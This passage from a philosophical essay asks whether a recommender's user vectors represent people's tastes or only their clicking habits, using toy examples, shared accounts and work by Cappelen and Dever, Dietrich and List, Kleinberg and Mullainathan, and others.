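Cappelen and Dever do not discuss the toy recommender, but their steps apply quite well to its outputs. The click probability of 0.40 for A and the romance is about clicking because the training labels were clicks. Survey labels would again make a better case for enjoyment. This also gives a firmer basis to Peters's distinction between psychometric and simple tracking. Only psychometric tracking trains on personality scores, so the two can produce outputs that differ in content even if their networks have the same design.

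The mental-file step helps determine whom a shared account's vector is about, a question the other theories mostly left open. Suppose that A made 70 of the last 100 clicks and A's partner made 30. If we count clicks to decide who is the file's dominant source, the file is about A, and the partner's clicks are misinformation about A. If A then stops using the account, the partner will eventually become the dominant source, and the file will be about the partner. At 50 clicks each, the file would not clearly be about either.

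The account works less well for the vector itself. Cappelen and Dever leave a network's internal states for later work, and −0.4 is an internal state that nobody used to label a training case. According to a *Philosophical Quarterly* review that shares the title of their book, *Making AI Intelligible*, the book's essential premise is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the matching human utterances. This premise is plausible for the output "high risk", but no human utterance matches −0.4.

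In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever tie what an AI system means less closely to human language. They stress that it takes further argument to show that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" means that Lucie is high risk. By the same reasoning, a banner reading "Because you love horror" does not show that the recommender's scores are about love.

They also suggest that some AI contents may match no human concept. In their example, a system searching for the cause of falling lifespans picks out a factor we have no word for, shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a spell of high pressure. We might learn the new category from examples or approximate it with a similar concept of our own. Many factors in a real recommender might be like this, and Koren and colleagues seem to be trying to approximate one when they interpret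 the first factor in the Netflix data.

A system's causal history can also support two different contents. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that at first detects loan defaults and later comes to detect costly defaults. A recommender could change in the same way if engineers started retraining it only on clicks that led to a renewed subscription. Staff might still call the output a click score, and we would have to decide when the earlier labels stopped determining what it meant.

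A more basic challenge comes from a view that Cappelen and Dever call "No-Content-Just-Evidence". On this view, Lucie's score of 550 has no content, though we can learn a lot from it, as we can from tree rings. If Lucie would have repaid the loan, the bank drew a wrong conclusion from misleading evidence, but the score was not false. This view also gives the simplest explanation of Peters's odd-sounding remark, since an operator can treat recommendations as evidence of what people want even if they have no content. The view is harder to accept for Lucie's score, because the bank issues it as a verdict on her and she can dispute it as inaccurate. It fits A's −0.4 much better, because nobody issues that number to anyone.

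### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the streaming company collapses but its servers keep running over the weekend. Nobody is monitoring the system, so on Peters's account the operators' mindreading has stopped, although A may still be using the app to work out what A wants. On King's account nothing has changed, because the app is still offering people films. Cappelen and Dever would presumably say that the scores mean what they did before the collapse, since the history that gave them their meaning is the same.

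Two services could have the same staff, training labels and recommendations but work differently inside. One turns each person's clicks into a vector and computes scores directly from it. The other runs a model of how the person would respond to different home pages and uses it to choose between them. Ramsey's job description challenge distinguishes the two, because only the second contains something that works like a map. King has to treat them alike, as does anyone who accepts Peters's argument from what operators would say. On Cappelen and Dever's account, the two services' final scores also have the same content.

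We could therefore accept that operators believe A wants horror films, that the app treats A accordingly and that its scores are about A, and still deny that −0.4 represents anything in A's mind. Conversely, suppose researchers found an internal state in a click-trained network that tracked A's taste rather than A's clicks. Someone who locates representation inside the network would then have strong evidence that it represents A's taste. But the finding would not change what the operators believe or how the app treats A, and on Cappelen and Dever's account the output would still be about clicks.

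## Behaviour or state of mind: which one the vector is about

If A's taste for romances differs from A's tendency to click on them, a vector can match the tendency and miss the taste. Some economists would say the two don't differ, because a preference is only a convenient redescription of a pattern in what someone chooses. Dietrich and List (2016) call this view behaviourism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real states that help to cause choices. On this view, preferences are like electrons, which are real even though we can't observe them directly.

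A's second number, −0.4, correctly predicts that A will click on 40% of the romances shown. If a preference is a pattern of choice, a vector that represents the pattern represents the preference. Engineers who say that embeddings capture preferences would then need to show only that the vector is a representation and not just a link in a causal chain. They would not need to find a mental state that causes the clicks. If a preference is a cause of choices, the same vector could represent A's clicks accurately without representing A's preferences.

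### Patterns of choice and causes of choice

It hardly matters which view we take in one idealised case, where someone's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk. Exactly one ranking of the options then fits those choices, so the ranking adds no information beyond them.

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show how this match can fail. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, the same guest takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the apples produces both choices, so a recommender that gave each apple a fixed score would mispredict at least one choice.

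Engineers could solve this by letting the scores depend on what else is available. A network might then learn that this guest never takes the largest apple, and predict the guest's choices perfectly. But its predictions would be the same whether the guest was being polite, wanted the host's approval or had complicated tastes. Dietrich and List argue that only some of these explanations may be true, even if they all fit the choices. The guest could tell us which is right, and might behave differently in a new situation.

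Dietrich and List don't accept the possible behaviourist reply that choices are the only evidence economists have. They also point out that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. By the same reasoning, a recommender could learn only from clicks and still have a vector about A's mind. But the toy recommender has no theory of how tastes produce clicks, whereas archaeologists have theories about how ways of life produce broken pots.

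Dietrich and List's main argument for mentalism is that we should provisionally accept whatever our best scientific theories are committed to. Physicists accept quarks on this basis, and theories of decision-making all contain something that plays the role of a preference. If the most accurate models of clicking in recommenders contain user factors, perhaps we should accept by the same argument that the factors are real.

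But Dietrich and List count a theory as committed only to what all its acceptable versions have in common. Flipping or stretching the toy recommender's axes changes A's second number but none of the predictions, so the acceptable versions don't agree on that number. Economists have a milder version of this problem. If a utility function u fits someone's choices under risk, so does 10u + 3, which is why most economists think it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

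In *Preferences*, Guala argues against both behaviourism and mentalism that preferences are dispositions whose effects depend on what the person believes, and that many different mechanisms can underlie them. For example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed, while Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice but have different preferences, so a preference can't simply be a pattern of choice.

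The same thing can happen with user vectors. Suppose A and another user, E, each click on 40% of romances, so both have −0.4. E doesn't much like romances. A does, but wrongly believes that the service only has dubbed versions. If the service announces that every romance is available with subtitles, A might start clicking on 60% of them while E stays at 40%. No one could have predicted this difference from their vectors. So even if preferences are dispositions, they are not the same as the tendency to click that the vector was trained to track.

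Guala's view is more helpful to engineers when people share an account. It allows committees to have preferences, so a couple who always choose films together could have joint preferences too. Their vector might represent those preferences even if neither person would make the same choices alone.

### Working back from clicks to minds

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) distinguishes predicting what people will do from inferring the state of mind behind it. The paper calls the second task an inversion problem and compares it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs physics, including how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. According to the paper, click logs often only seem easier to interpret than sonar data.

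Their main example is a "smart" pantry that tracks what you eat and restocks your kitchen. It keeps milk in stock and orders samples of unfamiliar foods that you turn out to like. But you can't resist Doritos, so you limit yourself to a few small bags at home. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, then orders more and more of them, and you end up eating far more Doritos than you want to. It is good at predicting what you will eat, but it has not learned your preferences, which is what its makers promised.

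Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Preferences in this sense are still dispositions to choose, so we can share their concern without believing in hidden mental causes. The pantry learns what you do with an open bag in front of you, whereas your preference is what you would order after thinking about it. A behaviourist therefore also has to say which choices count, because a good click predictor automatically represents preferences only if those choices are clicks.

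More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose A's score for romances is the sum of how much A enjoys them, e, and how tempting A finds them, t:

click score = e + t

A's score of −0.4 could come from e = −1 and t = 0.6, or from e = 0.2 and t = −0.6. With a million more clicks, we could estimate the sum e + t more precisely, but we still couldn't determine e or t separately.

A different kind of behaviour could help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that clicking on an article may be more automatic than reading it to the end. Suppose, similarly, that temptation has only half as much effect on whether A finishes a romance:

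finishing score = e + 0.5t

If A's finishing score is −0.7, the two scores differ by 0.3, which must equal 0.5t, so t = 0.6 and e = −1. But this answer assumes that temptation affects finishing half as much as it affects clicks. If it affected finishing only a quarter as much, t = 0.4 and e = −0.8 would fit A's behaviour equally well. The right weight therefore has to come from something other than A's behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to what people want, then applying the result to everyone else. They also want psychologists to supply mathematical models, which they say are still rare.

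They argue that the problem already affects real systems, citing an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of a different race or, in India, a different religion, even after the researchers controlled for how much the content interested the user. Yet users said they valued both groups' posts equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern.

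Kleinberg and Mullainathan's explanation is that people think before adding a friend but scroll through posts almost automatically. This fits a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased. The survey answers are weaker evidence because few people want to tell a researcher that they find posts by friends of another race less interesting.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare. People often justify recommenders by saying that they estimate what users prefer and use the estimates to recommend items that are good for those users. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of later research have contradicted.

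Their criticism is mainly about the justification, and it does not show that user vectors are never about mental states. A misleading trailer may make A badly want to see a film. A vector could represent that desire correctly even though satisfying it would do A no good. But if engineers defend the recommendations by claiming that a vector captures A's preferences, it is not enough for the vector to be about some mental state.

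### The vector as a hub

A defender of user vectors might point out that many kinds of past behaviour affect A's vector, which in turn affects A's scores for every film. Researchers who study animal minds have long debated whether this kind of structure is a sign of mindreading.

*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes the psychologist Andrew Whiten's proposal that an animal represents a mental state when it groups a variety of causes and effects under one internal code. Suppose there are four signs that a rival has seen some food, and four ways of responding. An animal that connected each sign to each response separately would need 4 × 4 = 16 links. If all four signs feed into one internal state that controls all four responses, the animal needs only 4 + 4 = 8. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable.

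A user vector is a hub between the films someone has watched and the films they might click on next. Suppose a service with 1,000 films predicts clicks from viewing histories. Linking every film directly to every film would take 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 numbers. Building user vectors from the histories, with two vectors of 50 numbers for each film, takes 2 × 1,000 × 50 = 100,000 numbers.

But this saving shows that the million links follow a fairly small number of patterns, not what produces them. Suppose people who watch on televisions choose long films and people who watch on phones choose short ones. Watching any of four long films would then predict clicks on four others, and a single number between them could reduce the 16 links to 8. That number would track which device someone uses, but the saving would be the same if it tracked a love of slow cinema.

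In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill accepts a similar point about animals. He had treated Whiten's criterion as sufficient for a theory of mind, meaning an ability to attribute mental states, but now thinks this was a mistake because something that isn't mental, such as having eaten something, can also link one behaviour to another.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, offer a more general objection. They accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables. For example, a chimpanzee can group pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display and expect an attack to follow. They doubt that the chimpanzee also thinks about the other's state of mind. To infer a mental state from a threat display, it would first have to recognise the display, which is already enough to predict the attack.

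Povinelli and Vonk apply this to experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant hadn't watched the experimenters hide it. In one version, a dominant whom Povinelli and Vonk call Joe watched, and then a different dominant, Mary, came to compete. A subordinate who took the food might have reasoned that Mary hadn't seen it, or it might only have learned that dominants go after food if they were present and facing it when someone hid it.

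The same objection applies to A's vector. The system could detect a dislike of romances only from A's viewing history, which is already enough to predict A's clicks.

Povinelli and Vonk suggest a way to test whether a chimpanzee represents what others see, and not just how they behave. The chimpanzee first wears each of two buckets over her head, a red one that she can't see through and a blue one that she can. She then begs for food from people wearing the same buckets. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she is probably using her own experience of seeing, because she has never watched anyone else behave with either bucket on.

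In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) doubts that a similar test with goggles would settle the question. A chimpanzee who has worn opaque goggles might learn only that she can't do things in them, and expect the same of others, without thinking about seeing. Andrews also points out that a hub can link seeing and hearing without standing for a mental state. It could stand for detection, which doesn't require a mind, since even litmus paper detects acid.

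Bugnyar and colleagues tested a related ability in ravens, which hide food and steal from one another's stores. They trained nine ravens to look through a peephole and find food that a person had hidden in the next room. Each raven then hid food while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of another raven. With the peephole open, the ravens hid their food faster and returned to improve their hiding places less often than when both the windows and the peepholes were closed. They behaved similarly when another raven could watch them through a window.

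The ravens could not have been responding to a rival's gaze, because no rival was visible. But as a group they didn't choose hiding places out of view of the peephole, so if they understood that another raven might see them, their understanding had limits.

The toy recommender could not take this kind of test, because it has no experiences of its own. Cameron Buckner, one of the raven researchers, suggests another criterion in the Brains Blog symposium. Following Dretske, he asks whether an animal can keep learning new signs of the same underlying state.

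Even a recommender that passed this test might not be tracking taste. Suppose a service adds a button for sending films to friends, and the recommender quickly learns to use clicks on it as evidence. If people send more films from their phones than from other devices, the recommender could be learning a new sign of which device they use.

Buckner argues that even if we knew everything about an animal's internal structure and how it relates to the world, we would still need a theory of representation to decide whether the animal represented mental states or only the evidence for them. Recommender engineers already have nearly this much knowledge about a value such as −0.4 in a user embedding.

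### How much the system has to understand

Some psychologists ask for much more than a hub. In *The Myth of Mindreading*, Butterfill (2022) discusses a standard from Josef Perner. We can think of a belief as a relation between a person and a situation, or between a person and a possibly mistaken representation of it. Perner thinks we usually manage with the simpler idea but need the idea of a representation to understand people who act on false beliefs.

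The toy recommender falls far short of this standard. Suppose A ignores a romance because its poster makes it look like a war film. To represent A's mistake, the system would have to distinguish what A thinks the film is from what it is. But it has only one vector for the film and one for A, and it computes the click prediction directly from the two. It could learn that A is unlikely to click, but it could not represent that A is wrong about the film.

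Butterfill gives a reason to question Perner's standard. Ancient philosophers were deeply puzzled about how anyone could think something false, yet they could surely have predicted that a person would look for an object where that person wrongly believed it was. If so, people may be able to reason about false beliefs without a theory of representation.

Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly propose a less demanding alternative called a minimal theory of mind. An animal or infant with this ability keeps track of what others have encountered and treats these encounters as leading to a state, "registration", which affects what those others do next. It doesn't need the concept of a belief.

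A streaming service might meet something like this standard. Suppose A is halfway through a series, and the service moves it from the top of the home page to a separate tab. If the system keeps a record of where A last saw the series, it could use that record to predict that A will mistakenly look at the top of the page first.

Whether this would be mindreading is debatable. In the symposium, Shannon Spaulding argues that someone who explains animals' abilities as behaviour-reading could accept the whole minimal theory. Tad Zawidzki suggests that we can group actions by their goals, or by what someone is in a position to know, without thinking about mental states. A record of where a series last appeared on A's screen seems to fit that description.

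A vector that fails these tests could still have content about A's mind. Spaulding distinguishes representing a mental state from representing it as a mental state. A fuel gauge can represent how much fuel is in a tank without having a concept of fuel. Similarly, −0.4 could represent A's dislike of romances even if the recommender had no concept of dislike.

These standards also fit beliefs better than preferences. For preferences, Butterfill recommends decision theory, which explains actions by combining what people want with how likely they think each outcome is. One simpler model uses a single ranking of outcomes for everybody, as does a recommender that shows everyone the most popular films. The toy recommender can rank films differently for each user, but it doesn't represent users' beliefs separately from their preferences, so it gives the same number to A, who thinks the romances are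 all dubbed, and E, who dislikes romances.

### When a factor is a real attribute

Psychologists who design personality tests face the same issue. If people's answers to 50 questions vary mainly along one dimension, that dimension might be a real trait, such as extraversion, or only a convenient summary of the answers. Their models are often almost identical to the toy recommender, with questions in place of films and answers in place of clicks. In a common type, the probability of a particular answer is a logistic function of the person's position on one or more hidden factors, each weighted by a number specific to the question.

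Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that such models make consistent sense only if we treat the hidden factor as real. They also warned that a factor explaining differences between people need not explain what happens within any one person. For example, people who watch a lot of romances may watch less horror than others, yet each person may watch more of both on rainy weekends. A factor with romance at one end and horror at the other would describe how users differ but not how A changes from week to week.

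Someone can also treat a factor as real without having evidence that it is. Suppose half of a service's users click on 60% of romances and half click on 40%, and each person's clicks are otherwise independent. If everyone sees the same two romances, 26% of all users will click on both, slightly more than the 25% expected if the clicks were unrelated across the whole group. The excess disappears among users with the same click rate. We would expect this pattern if a single factor explained why clicks on different romances go together. But that factor could be a taste for romances, a partner who uses the account or a home page that promotes romances to half of the users.

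Some systems compute a user's vector by adding up the user's history. We can calculate such a sum whether or not anything in the person corresponds to it, just as we can calculate a price index for any basket of goods. The vector may still correspond to a real attribute, since psychologists also add up questionnaire answers to estimate traits, but we need evidence other than the sum itself to show that it does.

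The Facebook study that Peters discusses provides some evidence of this kind, because its predictions from people's likes matched their answers to a separate personality questionnaire. When several explanations fit someone's choices equally well, Dietrich and List likewise recommend looking at new situations, what people say about their choices, and other psychological data.

### A model of "mental reward"

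*MTRec* (2025) tries to infer users' satisfaction from their behaviour alone. It notes that someone may click on a news article because of its headline and feel uncomfortable after reading it. The paper defines "mental reward" as the private feeling of satisfaction that follows each action, and assumes that users act to maximise it over time.

They then use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour in the data. The model gives each possible response to an item, such as clicking or skipping, a value Q that covers both the immediate reward and what the user can expect afterwards. Responses with higher Q are more likely. The immediate reward is what remains after subtracting the future:

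reward = Q − γ × (expected value of what follows)

The constant γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The model learns a range of possible rewards for each response, because the same person may react differently on different days. The developers then add these rewards to the training objective of an ordinary recommender, so that training favours items with high predicted reward as well as items people are likely to click on.

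The method performed well by the usual measures. On two sets of Amazon product reviews, it slightly improved the ranking accuracy of all eight recommenders tested and usually had a much larger effect on an estimate of long-term engagement. In a simulated online shop, it raised the average click rate from 54% to 68% for one recommender and from 71% to 91% for another. On a real short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, it increased average viewing time by about 7% in a seven-day test.

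However, clicks and viewing time measure engagement, and the smart pantry would also do well on them, because its owner eats more. *MTRec* acknowledges that it is almost impossible to check the predicted rewards directly, since there is no record of how satisfied users were. Its developers rely on indirect signs instead. For example, average predicted reward falls over a user's first ten steps, as it might if people were getting tired. The model also gives low rewards to some of the actions that users took. The developers interpret this as a mismatch between actions and preferences, but an inaccurate model could produce the same result.

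The assumption that users maximise their reward is a bigger problem. Suppose a click has Q = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the model assigns a value of 1 to what follows, the reward for the click is 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. If it assigns a value of 0, the reward is 1. So of two clicks with the same Q, the one with worse consequences gets the higher reward. This makes sense for people who always act in their own long-term interest, since they would accept bad consequences only in return for a lot of immediate satisfaction. It makes less sense for people who can't stop doing things they know are bad for them. The method has a psychological theory linking minds to behaviour, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend, but the theory leaves out the failures of self-control that worry them.

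Still, there is a better case that the reward is about a mental state than that A's −0.4 is. The reward is separate from the tendency to click, and within the model it explains why users choose as they do, which is the role that Dietrich and List associate with preferences. They also cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker's distinction between models that only predict behaviour correctly and models that also match the processes behind it. *MTRec* aims to match the processes, but its results concern only behaviour. The evidence so far therefore supports calling the reward a better summary of behaviour, but not a measure of satisfaction.

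Survey answers could change that. The platform could find pairs of videos with the same click rate and watch time but different rewards from the model, and ask viewers how satisfied they were with each. Or the developers could follow Carroll and colleagues and test the method on simulated users with known preferences, including some who keep clicking on things they would rather not watch.

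## When a user vector is wrong about a person

If A's vector represents A's state of mind, it must be possible for the vector to be wrong about it. Recommenders make mistakes constantly, but most are of other kinds.

The simplest failure is a bad prediction. The toy recommender gives A a 40% chance of clicking on tonight's romance, and A clicks. That alone doesn't make A's second number, −0.4, wrong. Even a long run of bad predictions might come from errors in the film vectors. If a war film has a romance's vector, the system will mispredict A's response to it even if A's own vector fits A well.

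A vector can also be out of date. Suppose −0.4 was right last year, but A now clicks on 60% of romances. King describes a similar mistake in a second version of the story about Celina, the student whose campus job other people choose for her. While travelling, she becomes more assertive and would now prefer to monitor the car parks. Her parents don't know this, so they reason sensibly from what she used to be like and pick the sales job. A phone call would correct their mistake, just as A's new clicks will correct A's number.

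The third failure is content that is false of the person, which can occur even when the predictions are accurate and the data are recent. Suppose again that A loves romances but reads them in paperback. The 40% click prediction is accurate and up to date, but if −0.4 means that A dislikes romances, the value is false. A thousand more clicks at the same rate would leave it unchanged. Conversely, a vector that correctly represents A's love of romances will predict badly in a month when A is too busy to watch anything.

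### Two people behind one account

Suppose F and G share an account and use it equally often. F clicks on every horror film and no romances, and G does the opposite. Half of the horror films and half of the romances shown on the account get a click. The vector (0, 0) gives both kinds of film a score of 0, and so a click probability of 0.50.

Training keeps the vector close to that point because F's and G's choices move it equally far in opposite directions. With a learning rate of 0.5, a click on a horror film raises the first number from 0 to 0.25, and ignoring one lowers it from 0 to −0.25. If F had a separate account, F's vector would be something like (4, −4), which gives a click probability of 0.98 for horror and 0.02 for romance.

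The vector (0, 0) is right about how often the account clicks on each kind of film. If it is about either F or G, it is badly wrong. It isn't right about the couple's joint preferences either, because F and G never choose together and so may not have any. If the vector isn't clearly about either person, as Cappelen and Dever's theory of files suggests for an evenly shared account, then it isn't false of F, but it is still useless to F.

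We therefore can't call the vector wrong until we know its target, which depends partly on the task. Baker and colleagues point out that we can describe a rat's task as getting through a maze or as finding food, and that the wall's texture may matter only under the second description, if the rat could climb out. Similarly, (0, 0) is ideal if the recommender's task is to predict the account's click rates, but it fails every evening if the task is to find something the person on the sofa will enjoy.

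*Reinforcement Learning-enhanced Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (2022) calls a single vector for a shared account "insufficient" and sorts the account's history into clusters that stand for different users. The click log can contain evidence for such a split. Suppose the account shows F or G one horror film and one romance each evening. If we treat the two click probabilities of 0.50 as independent, we should expect clicks on both films on a quarter of evenings and on neither film on another quarter. But F and G always click exactly one. Under independence, the chance of that happening on 20 evenings in a row would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so a single vector is clearly missing something.

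However, one person who wants horror on some evenings and romance on others would produce the same log. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes a method that divides the day into periods, treats each period as a separate "virtual user" and merges the similar ones. This method could easily split one person who watches cartoons at breakfast and horror at midnight into two users.

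We can measure how well such methods recover real people only if we know who was watching. In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) had this information for 272 two-person households. They merged each pair's film ratings and tried to separate them again. Their most successful method for detecting shared accounts first divides the films at random between two imaginary users. It then fits a vector to each user's ratings, reassigns each film to the user whose vector better predicts its rating, and repeats these two steps. In 41% of the households, the result matched the true division better than chance would easily explain. The researchers could also pick out a group containing about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts in that group had only one user.

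They then applied the method to about 54,000 Netflix accounts with many ratings. They classified 17,558 of them as shared under one statistical criterion but only 4,072 under a stricter one, and had no record of the real users to check either count against. One account seemed to combine a fan of children's films with a fan of dramas. The researchers suggest that a child and an adult shared it, but one parent could also have rated both kinds of film.

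Zhang and colleagues' results also show that prediction error is an imperfect guide to whether a system represents the people correctly. In the 272 two-person households, fitting two vectors instead of one produced recommendation lists with 14% more of the films that the household's members rated highest, but it also made errors in predicting ratings about 14% larger. The members of a household rated most films similarly, so dividing the films wrongly between them added more error than treating them as one person. When the researchers supplied the true division, two vectors did better in most households.

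*DisenReason* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of users per account vary. It builds a vector for the whole account, extracts a vector for one user, subtracts it and repeats until the latest user is too similar to the one before. On one set of logs from shared televisions, its top five suggestions included the next programme 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier method. But the researchers chose the similarity threshold that gave the best predictions. They show the inferred number of users for ten accounts without comparing it with the number of people who used them, so some of these "users" could be one person's moods. The system also averages the inferred users' vectors before it makes a prediction. In the toy example, averaging (4, −4) for F and (−4, 4) for G would give (0, 0) again.

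A real account may not even have a stable group of users. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of account sharing, describes one account with at least nine users, some of them strangers. When people share an account to split the cost, members often leave and new ones replace them. A vector for such an account could keep predicting clicks fairly well even if the people it is about change from year to year.

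Gifts and automatic playback cause similar problems on a smaller scale. King considers the possibility that Sara, who seemed to be planning a trip to the pool, bought her sunglasses as a present. If A buys romances for a sister every December, a vector that correctly predicts those purchases may still misrepresent A's taste. The service might also play the next episode while A is asleep and log a view that nobody chose.

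### What someone wanted before the offer

A system can be wrong in several ways about what a person wants, even when that person makes every choice on the account. King gives the example of someone who feels restless on a sunny Saturday and wants to do something active outdoors. A friend suggests water skiing, and the person eagerly agrees. Half an hour later the friend suggests a hike instead, and the person is disappointed, though they would have been just as pleased with the hike if the friend had suggested it first.

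King uses this example to distinguish three kinds of inaccuracy:

| What the person wants | What someone attributes to them | Inaccuracy | Result of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go water skiing | To go for a hike | Simply wrong | A hike frustrates the aim |
| To do something active outdoors | To go for a hike | Over-specific | A hike satisfies the aim |
| To go for a hike | To do something active outdoors | Under-specific | Water skiing would frustrate the aim |

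Over-specific attributions are hard to notice because people accept them. If A wants something light and the app offers a particular romance, A may well click. The system then records a success and raises A's second number. But A might have clicked just as readily on a comedy, so the click does not show that A wanted a romance before the app offered one.

Recommenders are especially prone to this mistake because they can't suggest "something light" without suggesting a particular film. King notes that offering a list of options reduces the problem. A vector could also be more accurate than the recommendation, if it represents only that A likes romances in general while the app treats A as wanting the one it recommends.

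King thinks it is hard to test how specific people's aims are, because what they accept doesn't reveal this. But random offers can provide some evidence. Suppose that each evening the app randomly offers A either only a romance or only a comedy, and A accepts each genre 60% of the time it is offered. These figures add up to 120%, so on at least 20% of evenings A would have accepted either. On those evenings, it would be too specific to say that A wanted a romance.

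After people accept an offer, their aims often change to fit it. The person in King's example did want to go water skiing by the time the friend suggested hiking. King argues that people tend to keep specific aims once they adopt them, so attributing an overly specific aim to someone can lead them to adopt it.

### When the person changes to fit the vector

The same thing can happen to longer-lasting tastes. Suppose a new user, H, would click on half of the romances shown. The service knows nothing about H yet, so it sets the second number in H's vector to 0.8, copied from people of H's age, which gives a click probability of 0.69. It fills H's home page with romances and does not update the number for six months. H gradually comes to like romances, and by the end clicks on 69% of them.

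If the number describes H's current tendency to click, it was false at first and became true. If it is a forecast for six months ahead, it was true all along, although it helped cause the result. It might also be an instruction to make H into someone who clicks on 69% of romances. In that case it was never true or false, and the service eventually carried it out.

One way to decide whether the number is a description or an instruction is to look at what the system changes when the number and H's clicks don't match. King follows a traditional distinction between beliefs, which should change to fit the world, and aims, which lead us to change the world to fit them. When H's clicks don't match the prediction, the toy recommender's training rule changes the number. Nothing in the system keeps the number fixed and adjusts the page until H's clicks match. The number may also instruct the ranking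 layer to put romances at the top, but the layer does that on the first day, long before H's taste changes. So the best description is that the number was false of H and became true. A system that learned to steer people towards a profitable pattern of clicking would be a better candidate for holding instructions about them.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, make a similar distinction. They argue that a "prediction" is no longer a prediction if everyone involved treats it only as a means of producing an outcome. Their main concern is real predictions whose effects hide their errors. They imagine a software bug that makes a city's crime forecasts random. One police captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem to come true. Another captain changes only which officers patrol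 the hotspots, so she notices that the forecasts are wrong and has a reason to look for the fault. A recommender that picked new users at random and filled their pages with romances could likewise seem to have predicted their tastes correctly.

King and Mertens also distinguish changing the thing predicted from changing how people measure it. A teacher who expects a student to do well might set harder exercises, from which the student learns more, or might just mark the student's essays more generously. H's click rate could rise without any change in taste, because films at the top of a page get more clicks. In that case, only the measure has changed if the number represents H's taste, but the thing predicted has changed if the number represents H's tendency to click on what the service shows.

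A control group would help show whether the recommendations made the prediction come true. Suppose the service gives many new users a second number of 0.8, then shows half of them romance-filled pages and the other half ordinary ones. If the first group ends up clicking on 69% of romances and the second stays at 50%, the recommendations produced the match. If both groups reach 69%, the prediction would have come true anyway. The recommendations could still have made it come true for the first group, just as a bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one.

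### What a system can find out about its own errors

The toy recommender has only one error signal, the difference between a click and its predicted probability. These differences average out to zero both for F and G's account and for A, who loves romances but rarely clicks on them. A's clicks on this service may show no pattern that reveals this taste. On its own, the recommender can detect only errors about clicks, so it cannot detect that it is wrong about A's taste.

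Gładziejewski requires that a system be able to find out when its representation is wrong, so a user vector whose errors the system can't detect would not qualify as a representation. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) makes a related proposal, that experimenters should test whether an alleged representation can produce error signals. But the theories of Millikan, Neander and Shea don't require a system to detect its own errors, so on their accounts a vector's content could be false even if only an outsider could tell.

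Errors can also persist because they are useful. Baker and colleagues point out that some animals benefit from representing predators as nearby too often, because running away for no reason is much less harmful than being eaten. Suppose a service automatically plays another episode whenever it estimates that someone wants one. The viewer can dismiss an unwanted episode with one tap, but the service loses an hour of viewing if it fails to play an episode the viewer would have watched. Training for total viewing time could then favour estimates that exaggerate how much people want to keep watching.

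A survey gives the system a second signal. Suppose a larger recommender estimates A's taste first and predicts clicks from it in a later stage. It predicts that A will click on 40% of romances and say they enjoyed 30% of those. A does click on 40%, but reports enjoying 80% of those. This is a reason to revise the system's estimate of A's taste but keep its click prediction. The toy recommender couldn't make this correction, because any change to A's second number also changes the click prediction.

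When survey answers differ from what the system predicted, it has still only found a prediction error. But we also learn that we have misjudged a friend's tastes from what the friend says and does, without direct access to the friend's mind. Detecting this kind of error requires evidence that bears on the person's state of mind separately from the behaviour already predicted, and a way to revise the estimate of that state without changing the predictions of that behaviour.

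A survey provides such evidence only if the system hasn't already influenced the answers. *Mental AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that infer people's states of mind and act on those inferences, gives as its main example a system that infers that someone is anxious, chooses its questions and advice accordingly, and later finds that the person reports anxiety. The inference may have been right from the start. But the system may also have made the person anxious, taught them to interpret ambiguous feelings as anxiety, changed how they express themselves, or affected which evidence entered the record. We can't tell which of these happened from closer agreement between the system's inference and the person's report.

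The paper distinguishes measures such as task completion from measures such as self-reported anxiety, which depend partly on how people interpret themselves. Questions about enjoyment are of the second kind. If H's home page has a banner reading "Because you love romance", H may start to agree with it, and H's survey answers will then match the vector even if H enjoys the films no more than before.

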